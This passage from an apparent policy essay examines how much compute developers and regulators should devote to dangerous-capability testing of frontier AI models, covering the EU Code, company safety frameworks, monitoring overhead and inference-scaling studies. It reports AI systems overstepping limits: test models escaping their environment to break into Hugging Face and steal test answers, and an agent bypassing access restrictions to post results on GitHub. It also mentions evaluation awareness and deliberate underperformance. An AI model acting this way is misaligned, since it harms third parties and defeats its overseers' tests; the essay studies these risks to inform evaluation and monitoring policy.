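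The Commission has more precise powers over compute when it tests a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an order for access to a model may specify minimum performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much it can process per second). The company must also make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. An order could require 6,600 tokens per second for a week if the test needs it. The regulator would then be setting the amount of compute by what the test requires rather than as a percentage. This power applies only to the Commission's own evaluations, but a developer could use the same units in its agreements with external evaluators.

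### Company policies and state laws

The large developers' policies also begin with a decision. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure common to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company lists the ways a model could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for those harms, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company takes some action, such as not releasing it.

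The procedure's weak point is its assumption, noted by Barnett and Thiergart, that a model is probably not dangerous if testers could not get it to perform well. This is reasonable only if the testers tried hard enough, which depends partly on compute. A policy can name every danger and set a clear threshold for each, but unless it also specifies how hard testers must try, a company can pass by trying less.

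Anthropic now puts considerable weight on outside review. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, provides for risk reports on its models and external review of those reports, and has a section on the reviewers' timing and access. An earlier revision, in April, let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, request such reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This gives somebody other than management a say in who checks the evidence. But reviewing a report takes far less compute than testing the model again. A reviewer who finds that a test was too short needs the company to run it for longer, or needs the chips to do so, which the EU's external evaluators are supposed to have.

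Governments have built on these company policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Dean and Larsen want companies to include compute figures in their SB 53 frameworks. A company could also use its framework to publish a testing plan covering which dangers it will test for, how much compute it will use, and what would make it continue past that amount. The figures would then be more useful because readers could compare the compute a company used with the compute it had said it needed.

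When the EU's Code appeared, its demands went well beyond what most companies were already doing. CSET cited an assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.

### Turning "adequate" into questions

A budget based on need depends on what counts as "adequate", which the Code doesn't define. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal could make the term more concrete by having developers state the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. The main assumptions are that the company has thought of the relevant dangers, that its tasks are good stand-ins for them, and that its testers drew out what the model can do. Compute matters most for the last of these. An outsider could use the questions below to check that assumption and whether a developer has met the Code's resource clauses.

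| Question | What the developer would show | Sign of too little compute |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plan come before the results? | A dated list of tests, with the results that would change the decision | The plan lists only tests that the company finished |
| Were scores still rising when the budget ran out? | Scores at a quarter, half and all of the compute per attempt | The last doubling still raised the score |
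| How many repeats did the testers run? | Attempts per task, and the rarest fault they could expect to catch | One attempt per task |
| Which tests did the company drop or shorten? | Planned and completed runs side by side, with reasons | Lack of chips is among the reasons |
| Did the testers have what an attacker would have? | The tools, fine-tuning and model versions they used | They tested only the version that refuses |
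| Why did failed attempts fail? | Counts of crashes, refusals and runs that hit a limit | Many runs ended at the time or token limit |
| Did external evaluators get what they requested? | Compute and days requested, and compute and days granted | The company granted much less than they requested |

The question about rising scores is probably the most useful. Suppose a developer decided in advance not to release a model in the normal way if it could complete half of a set of hacking tasks. As the testers double the tokens per attempt, the model completes 22, then 31, then 40 percent before the compute runs out. The developer could truthfully report that the model stayed below the threshold, but 40 percent is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and another doubling or two could take it past 50. If the scores had been 22, 23 and 23 percent, more tokens probably wouldn't have helped,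 though better tools might have.

A company is sometimes justified in dropping a test. If early results show that a model's ability in some area is dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards, the remaining tests of that ability may not matter. Outsiders should worry when a company drops a test before answering the question it was meant to settle.

An auditor could answer most of these questions from logs, so a fixed share is not much easier to verify than a budget set by what the tests require. Outsiders would still need experts to judge whether the company tested for the right dangers with the right tasks. A company could answer every question in the table well while running tests that have little to do with real attacks.

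Much of the evidence should already exist. Signatories of the Code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The public may see very little of this, because companies have to publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce the risks. For now, the AI Office and external evaluators are best placed to use such a checklist.

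### When the developer judges its own tests

Critics can object that the Code lets a company short of chips decide how many are adequate. The company chooses the tests, supplies the compute and, as CSET notes, sets its own acceptable level of risk. The 20 business days are only an example. If the company searches early for qualified external evaluators and fails to appoint any, it can go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

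Part of the reply is that the company doesn't have the last word. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports that the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. That would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly evaluator or claim that it couldn't find a good one. The office is also considering embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over a long period. They could see a test being cut short, which someone who visits for two weeks before the release might miss. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. Open questions include how long embedded evaluators should stay and whether they could publish what access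 they requested and what the company refused.

This depends on the AI Office having enough people to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that much of the talent would go elsewhere if hiring followed the usual procedures.

The objection still has force when we compare this approach with a fixed share. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge at least contained a number, so once insiders spoke up, everyone could see that the company had fallen short. If a company promises "adequate" compute and provides too little, it hasn't missed any stated figure. The promise can be checked only if the company writes down its estimate beforehand, and the Code's resource appendix doesn't require it to publish one.

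### The industry's complaint about external evaluators

Companies objected to some of these provisions while the experts were still drafting. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that giving external evaluators sufficient time, engineering support and compute on request goes "far beyond the still-evolving norms". At the time, developers gave selected assessors access under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. The paper proposes that the Code recognize other kinds of outside assessment after release, such as independent research and rewards for people who report flaws.

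This was probably an accurate description of the norms, but companies had set those norms themselves, so it is little evidence of what the tests need. Assessment after release also can't inform the decision to release. The concern about security is more serious, because giving an evaluator deep access to a model creates another way for secrets to leak. The final text addresses this by requiring evaluators to have security protocols and protect confidential information, and it keeps the requirement to give them adequate resources.

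The same paper also argues against committing to a specific percentage of engineering hours, because that would lock in current methods when companies should be developing better ones, including tools that automate the work. This is a good argument against fixed shares in general. If a new method halves the compute a test needs, a company with a fixed share gains nothing from adopting it, while one with a budget based on need can use the saved compute for other work. Appendix 3.4 of the final Code requires "adequate staffing" and gives no percentage.

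### A standard without a ceiling

Executives worry instead that testers can always ask for more compute. Doubling the tokens again or running another thousand repeats might reveal something, and no result is ever completely certain. With a fixed share, the rest of the company at least knows how much compute it could lose to testing.

A company that starts from the decision its tests must inform can stop testing once no plausible further result would change what it does. The Code is compatible with this because it calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk and lets a company use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule the risk out. Testing for misuse is also limited because testers have to match particular kinds of attackers, whose money and skills are finite.

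These limits are much weaker when the danger is the model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no human attacker to match in that case, so testers have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do. They don't know every way of drawing out its abilities, and the model might deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming that testers had reached that limit. A larger budget would help with some of this, but a developer could still be unsure however much compute it used.

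A company can cap its spending in such cases by deciding beforehand what to do if the compute runs out before a test gives a clear result. It could treat the test as failed, assume the model has the dangerous ability, and then either pay for more testing or protect against the ability, whichever costs less. If strong protection is cheap, or the company would need it anyway, the case for a very large testing budget is much weaker.

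## The case for spending the compute on other safeguards

If a developer will need strong protections whatever the tests find, it could spend compute on those first and keep the tests modest. Supporters of this view point out that by the time of a pre-release test, employees and AI agents may have used the model inside the company for months, and that testers can try only a tiny sample of what customers will ask it to do. Additional compute might prevent more harm if the company used it to test the model earlier or to monitor it in use.

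Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of highly advanced AI, made a similar argument in a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, speaking for himself and not his employer. Companies want to launch a model as soon as they have it, so if the tests must finish before launch, testers come under pressure to make them fast, and they have limited ability to resist.

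Shah would rely on a safety buffer instead. He thinks models' abilities grow fairly smoothly, so the last model's abilities roughly predict the next one's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and that scores rise by about 5 points a month. A developer that sets its warning threshold at 45 percent has about three months after reaching it before a model becomes dangerous. If last month's model scored 35 percent, the developer can release the new one without repeating the test.

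The same buffer lasts only six weeks if the pace of progress doubles. Shah expects AI abilities to keep rising smoothly relative to the compute and labor put into them, even if they rise much faster relative to calendar time. A developer using a buffer should therefore schedule each test by the compute and labor it has used since the previous test, rather than by date.

Shah makes an exception for harmful tendencies, which can change sharply between versions because small changes late in training can have large effects. A company that relies on a model's good behavior therefore has to test each version before launch.

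### Testing before the company uses the model

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful model can harm the public before its release. A thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals while it has access to the company's systems. The paper contrasts this with cars and toys, which manufacturers test before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what future models will be able to do, and avoid developing any that their safeguards can't handle.

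In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the companies building the most advanced AI systems to be the first to use them. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and still had not released it to the public four months later. Tests delayed until public release would have come too late for anything the model did inside Anthropic during those months.

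Outside evaluators have had the same problem. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, testing the model alone can't show whether the company monitors every place where employees use the model.

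*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed waiting period before a company uses a new model internally. The company would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime. The wait would ease the pressure Shah describes, because a company gains little by finishing its tests on day 3 if it can't use the model until day 10. Anthropic is trying a narrower version, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research.

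OpenAI has already moved some testing earlier. It required an evaluation of Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before allowing broader internal use.

### When a test causes the harm

In July 2026 a safety test led to a real cyberattack. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was measuring the hacking ability of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to find out the most they could do. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them.

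Testing required before release could not have prevented this attack, because the model that mainly drove it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The incident also complicates the case for more testing of any kind. Test versions of a model that don't refuse requests are more dangerous than the versions customers get. If the test environment is poorly secured, each extra attempt at a hacking task adds risk. A testing budget should therefore include the cost of a safe environment, with isolated machines, strict limits on internet access and monitoring.

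OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. In mid-August a significant amount of work on Astra was still waiting, though OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Weak containment had probably delayed the testers' work too.

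### Watching models at work

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. For each of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI's safety monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies a lot between types of work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company will not bill customers for it. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since August 7 it has also covered all other work that Astra does with tools. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the covered inference's share of the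 company's total compute. If that share were 30 percent at a given company, monitoring would take another 6 percent of its total compute, and if it were 5 percent, monitoring would take another 1 percent.

Monitoring can catch behavior that no tester thought to look for, and it continues for as long as the company runs the model. OpenAI retrospectively evaluated the safeguards it used for customers at the time of the Hugging Face attack and concluded that they would have prevented it. The company was judging its own safeguards, but its conclusion is plausible because it had switched them off for the original test.

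Monitoring depends partly on being able to read a model's reasoning, which is getting harder. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying this ability "has no good substitute now". Monitoring also tends to reveal dangerous behavior only after it has started, and some harms take less than 30 minutes.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It continued smaller training runs and evaluations while the largest run was on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. A pause delays a company's work, but it frees chips that testers could use.

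OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for California to update SB 53 so that other developers must also monitor their models during training and evaluation.

### Releasing in stages and learning from use

Developers can also learn about a model by letting a few people use it before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it got around restrictions on outside access and also posted them publicly on GitHub.

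OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, improved its training and monitoring, and restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior. OpenAI judged the failures that the safeguards missed to be minor.

Learning from use needs little extra compute at first, because employees or customers wanted the work done anyway. Each task they give the model also serves as a rollout that testers don't have to run, although someone has to monitor it. The company needs more compute later, when it turns what it has learned into tests. OpenAI's system card for Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. If each task took a million tokens, a figure invented for illustration,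 54,000 tasks would take 54 billion tokens, 27 times as many as the earlier example of 200 tasks with ten attempts each.

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the staged release OpenAI planned for Astra. A small group of testers would get access to its most advanced hacking abilities first, followed by more cybersecurity defenders through an access program. Other users would get a more restricted version, and OpenAI would monitor customers' use much as it monitors its own.

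Some writers think delaying a model's release can itself be harmful. AI Futures Notes warns that if a company delays only the public release, it can use the model to build a stronger one while outsiders fall further behind. The post tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It accepts that a delay reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public release may help rivals speed up their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go further and bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

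If delays are harmful for this reason, that is also an argument for giving testers more chips at once, so that they finish sooner.

A company also has to make real fixes based on what it learns from use. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for withdrawing its long-running model but argues that the new safeguards mostly catch bad behavior without removing its cause. He writes that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching individual failures.

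### What a test before release adds

METR believes tests before release are probably necessary, though insufficient, and OpenAI still calls them essential. One reason is that a test with a threshold forces a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires such safeguards during development as well. On August 7, tests of Astra produced results so strong that OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. According to Constantin, these results and the Hugging Face attack drove the decision to pause training. They also led OpenAI to extend its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The tests therefore helped OpenAI decide where to use its other safeguards.

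That decision came during development, so a threshold is useful well before release too. However, a company can choose not to follow it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control.

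Outsiders can also check a release much more easily than internal use. A release has a public date, and AI Futures Notes points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that ambiguities in the scope of frontier AI regulations enacted or proposed in 2025 could leave internal systems uncovered.

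Embedded evaluators could provide some of the missing evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies have committed to hosting them during training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources. They would need compute throughout development to run their own tests.

Testing before release matters most when a company can't take the model back. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, train away the refusals and run the model without monitoring. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service first and learn from that, but once the weights are public, it can't limit who uses them. It then has to rely mainly on tests done before publication, which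 should include versions without refusals because some users will make them. Even a hosted model can cause permanent harm, since withdrawing it doesn't delete instructions a user has already saved for making a pathogen.

OpenAI's results also support Shah's exception for harmful tendencies. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test of whether models facing very hard hacking tasks would try to attack the systems around them instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. A developer that judged Astra by Sol's behavior would have been badly wrong, and the next model could behave worse than the one before it. Astra's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Transformer reports that the model can detect when it is being evaluated.

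### What competes with a testing reserve

The table applies these ideas to the earlier hypothetical $20 million round of tests. The cost of testing partly trained versions is also hypothetical.

| Use of compute | Effect on the testing reserve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests before internal use | Moves it earlier | The $20 million round happens before employees use the model |
| Tests during training | Enlarges it | Five lighter rounds at $2 million each add $10 million |
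| Monitoring the tests | Enlarges it | At 20 percent, the $20 million round costs $24 million |
| Monitoring research and customers' use | Competes with it | The cost continues for as long as the model runs |
| Pausing training | May free chips for it | The company loses time |
| Staged release | Competes slightly, through monitoring | Failures that users find become new tests |

A developer that follows METR's advice therefore needs at least as much compute for testing, and some of it months sooner. A reserve available only in the last two weeks before release would not be enough.

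Monitoring is the main safeguard competing with testing for compute. If monitoring work costs 20 percent as much as running it, giving up a 1 percent testing reserve, about $56 million a quarter at Anthropic, would pay to monitor another $280 million of work, or 5 percent of the company's compute. That would be a good trade if the work involved unmonitored agents with access to sensitive systems, but not if the company already monitored its riskiest work and still didn't know whether its new model could help someone make a pathogen.

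If a company skipped tests for dangerous capabilities and assumed the worst about every new model, it would have to pay for its strictest safeguards even when a model didn't need them, and those safeguards would block more of its customers' legitimate requests. It would still need compute to test whether the safeguards worked and whether the model had harmful tendencies.

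## How much compute it takes to find out what a model can do

Testers usually stop each attempt at a limit on tokens, steps or time, so a low score may only mean that they stopped too early. This mattered less when many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, because a bigger budget mostly raised the cost, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The paper is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Since November 2025, frontier models have productively used 10 to 50 times the budgets that testers typically allow in hacking tests.

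Tasks that take people longer also take models more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares task length with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that takes a skilled person a minute takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software. If the trend holds, a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones safety testers most want to know about.

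### Reading a score against its budget

Testers can plot the share of tasks solved against the tokens used, rather than report a score at one arbitrary limit. The whole curve takes no more compute than testing at the highest limit alone. If every attempt may use up to 50 million tokens, and the testers record how many tokens each success took, they can calculate the score at 1, 5 or 10 million from the same attempts. They usually plot the token budget on a logarithmic scale, so that each equal step to the right multiplies it by the same factor.

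If a model's score is still rising when a test reaches its compute limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the compute needed to raise it further grows quickly. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the compute budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 5 points, gaining another 20 takes sixteen times as much compute.

Whether a curve has flattened is partly a matter of definition. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it:

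g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result, g, is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute would add at the current pace. They treat a curve as having reached a plateau if g is below 1, which is fairly strict. A model whose score rises from 40 to 40.6 percent as its budget doubles looks flat on most charts, but its g is 2, so it is still improving.

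### What the experiments found

In the hacking study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that runs similar tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the agent and its result. Both let the agents summarize their earlier work and continue when their working memory was full. Older and newer models both improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to give precise success rates.

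McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. On the five benchmarks that don't test hacking, six models attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose from the largest budget testers commonly use to the budget in this study.

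| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
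| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. The FrontierMath result is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

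In the hacking tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 short exercises. Five models also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 milestones that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of them were still improving at 100 million tokens, and no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

These limits also affect estimates of how fast AI is progressing. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, this rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it is longer than any task in AISI's set, where the longest is 12 hours. However, The Decoder reports a similar jump in a study by Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2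 million to 10 million tokens.

Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, testing with a small budget also understates the progress from one model to the next. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. It had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that task lengths were doubling every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60 percent steeper, they would double about every 3 months. Shah's safety buffer relies on the last model's results to predict the next one's. At the faster rate, a buffer of two doublings would last about six months, but a developer testing with small budgets would think it had more than nine.

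### What a plateau proves

A plateau is better evidence of what a model can do than a rising curve, but it only shows that more compute of the same kind didn't help the tested model with the tools it had. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving, seemingly because it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview also stopped improving, but probably because it had already completed most of the milestones.

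Sometimes the testing software causes a model's performance to plateau as its token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when a model gave nearly the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the models received no feedback, 92 percent of attempts ended this way and only 8 percent ran out of tokens. A larger budget couldn't have changed the outcome of those 92 percent, but a prompt or tool that pushed the model toward a new approach might have.

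Testers can also get better results from the same compute by splitting it into several attempts. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget when it worked in one long attempt. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget into ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50 to 78 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share rose from 42 to 61 percent. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

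Ten attempts help an attacker only if they can tell which one worked. Someone breaking into a server finds out immediately, whereas someone following instructions for a toxin may not know which of ten recipes is right. Feedback during an attempt also makes extra compute more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the software told models whether their answers were right, and 8.3 when it didn't. Testers should therefore give a model as much feedback as the attacker they have in mind would get, which for hacking is usually a lot.

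A developer that cites a plateau as evidence of safety should show that the plateau persists when testers use the compute differently. Testers should at least try both long attempts and repeated short ones.

### When more reasoning didn't help

Giving a model more compute for reasoning does not always raise its measured accuracy. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They also compared four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), accuracy was the same or lower at the higher setting. They write in the abstract that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 combinations include ties.

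This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems to. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while AISI varied the total budget by millions of tokens. The models were also older, the most recent being Claude Opus 4.1. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) notes that each combination was run once, so some of the differences are probably luck. Kapoor and colleagues also found that higher token use went with higher accuracy on six of the nine benchmarks.

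Their finding is still a useful warning to testers who assume that turning every setting to maximum shows the model's best performance. If a model scores 45 percent with little reasoning and 40 percent with a lot, the higher score is the better estimate of what an attacker could get from it, unless the difference is due to chance. AISI also cautions that METR's results suggest larger budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks.

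A better scaffold may improve results more than extra tokens. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one, using the same models. The specialized scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a software benchmark and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. Building a specialized scaffold mainly takes engineers' time, not compute. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold throughout. A developer with plenty of compute and a poor scaffold could still badly underestimate what its model can do.

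### Testing for what attackers can afford later

Even if testers spend as much as today's attackers can, the same money will buy attackers more next year. Cottier (2025) points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough testing of new models might cost millions of dollars a year, while the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. An ability that only a well-funded tester can elicit at first may soon be within reach of many people, so developers that skip the expensive tests could have little time to prepare.

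A rule of thumb follows from this. Suppose a result costs C today, and its cost falls by a factor f each year. After t years it costs C ÷ fᵗ. An attacker with a budget of B can afford it once C ÷ fᵗ is no more than B, or in other words, once C is no more than B × fᵗ. To cover what that attacker could do t years from now, testers therefore have to spend up to:

B × fᵗ

The best recent estimate of f comes from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a study of the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that wants to know what an attacker with $10,000 could do in one year would have to spend $130,000 now, or $1.69 million to look two years ahead. For the adversary described in the EU's code, who has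 up to €1 million, the amounts are €13 million and €169 million. The last figure is more than three times the hypothetical quarterly reserve of $56 million.

The result is very sensitive to f. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other researchers' estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold for two mathematics benchmarks. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A developer testing its own model doesn't pay that premium, so the compute would probably cost it less than the formula gives.

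The formula's main weakness is that the 13-fold figure compares successive models. A result gets cheaper mostly because somebody releases a better or smaller model that can do the same thing, while the old model's price may barely change. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured both effects using about 21,000 posted prices. The price of a given model fell by only about 10 percent a year, while prices adjusted for model quality roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens.

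The table applies these rates to the attacker with $10,000. The last row assumes that the fall slows steadily over the two years.

| How fast the cost falls each year | What the estimate compares | Testing budget to look one year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold (Zhu) | The same model over time | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | Models on sale, adjusted for quality | $21,000 | $43,000 |
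| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | The cheapest way to reach a given score | $130,000 | $1.7 million |
| 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye) | The same, for a score models have only just reached | $380,000 | $3.5 million |

The right row depends on the decision. For a developer deciding whether to offer a model on its own servers, the first row is usually closest. Attackers who use that model next year will pay about what they pay now, and any newer model they switch to should have had its own tests. A developer that publishes the weights should use a higher rate, because users can run the model on cheaper hardware and improve the software around it. Roodman and Bye's comparison with other technologies implies that computing power gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, not counting software improvements.

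The 13-fold rate is more useful for preparing society than for deciding whether to release a model. If $130,000 of testing shows that today's model can break into a common type of server, defenders have perhaps a year before the same attack costs $10,000. But testing an old model with a huge budget may not reveal everything a new model will do with a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens. The older models may have been unable to solve some of those tasks on any budget.

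### Estimating from cheaper runs

Developers could save a lot of compute if they could predict the results of large tests from smaller ones. The regular gains in AISI's hacking tests make this look possible. In a made-up example, a model solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt, 10 percent with 4 million and 15 percent with 8 million. If testers assume that each doubling keeps adding 5 percentage points, they would predict about 28 percent at 50 million. They would have used at most 16 percent of the tokens that a full test at 50 million allows.

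If their threshold for extra safeguards were 25 percent, they could act on this prediction without running the full test. If the threshold were 60 percent, the model would have to improve more than twice as fast as predicted to cross it by that budget. The full test matters most when the prediction falls just below the threshold, because a small error could then change the decision.

The trend at smaller budgets does not always hold at larger ones. In The Last Ones, testers who stopped at 20 million tokens would have seen no model complete the attack, and extrapolating from those results would have predicted no completions at larger budgets either. Counting the milestones an agent reaches would give testers more data, though an agent can pass many milestones and still get stuck at the last one. Gains from larger budgets can also slow as a model runs out of tasks it can solve.

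Testers also can't safely assume that a new model will have the same slope as an earlier one. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, the two oldest models' scores on FrontierMath flattened early, while later models' scores generally kept improving. A prediction based on the oldest models would have been too low, making the later ones look safer than they were.

Running fewer tasks is another way to save compute, but it works much better for question-and-answer benchmarks than for tests of agents. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the compute for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for tests in which the agent has to train a model. A ranking is also less useful for safety testing than for a leaderboard, because the developer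 needs to know whether its model crosses a threshold. The method for agents keeps only the tasks that past agents solved 30 to 70 percent of the time, so it removes the hardest tasks, where a dangerous new ability would be most likely to appear.

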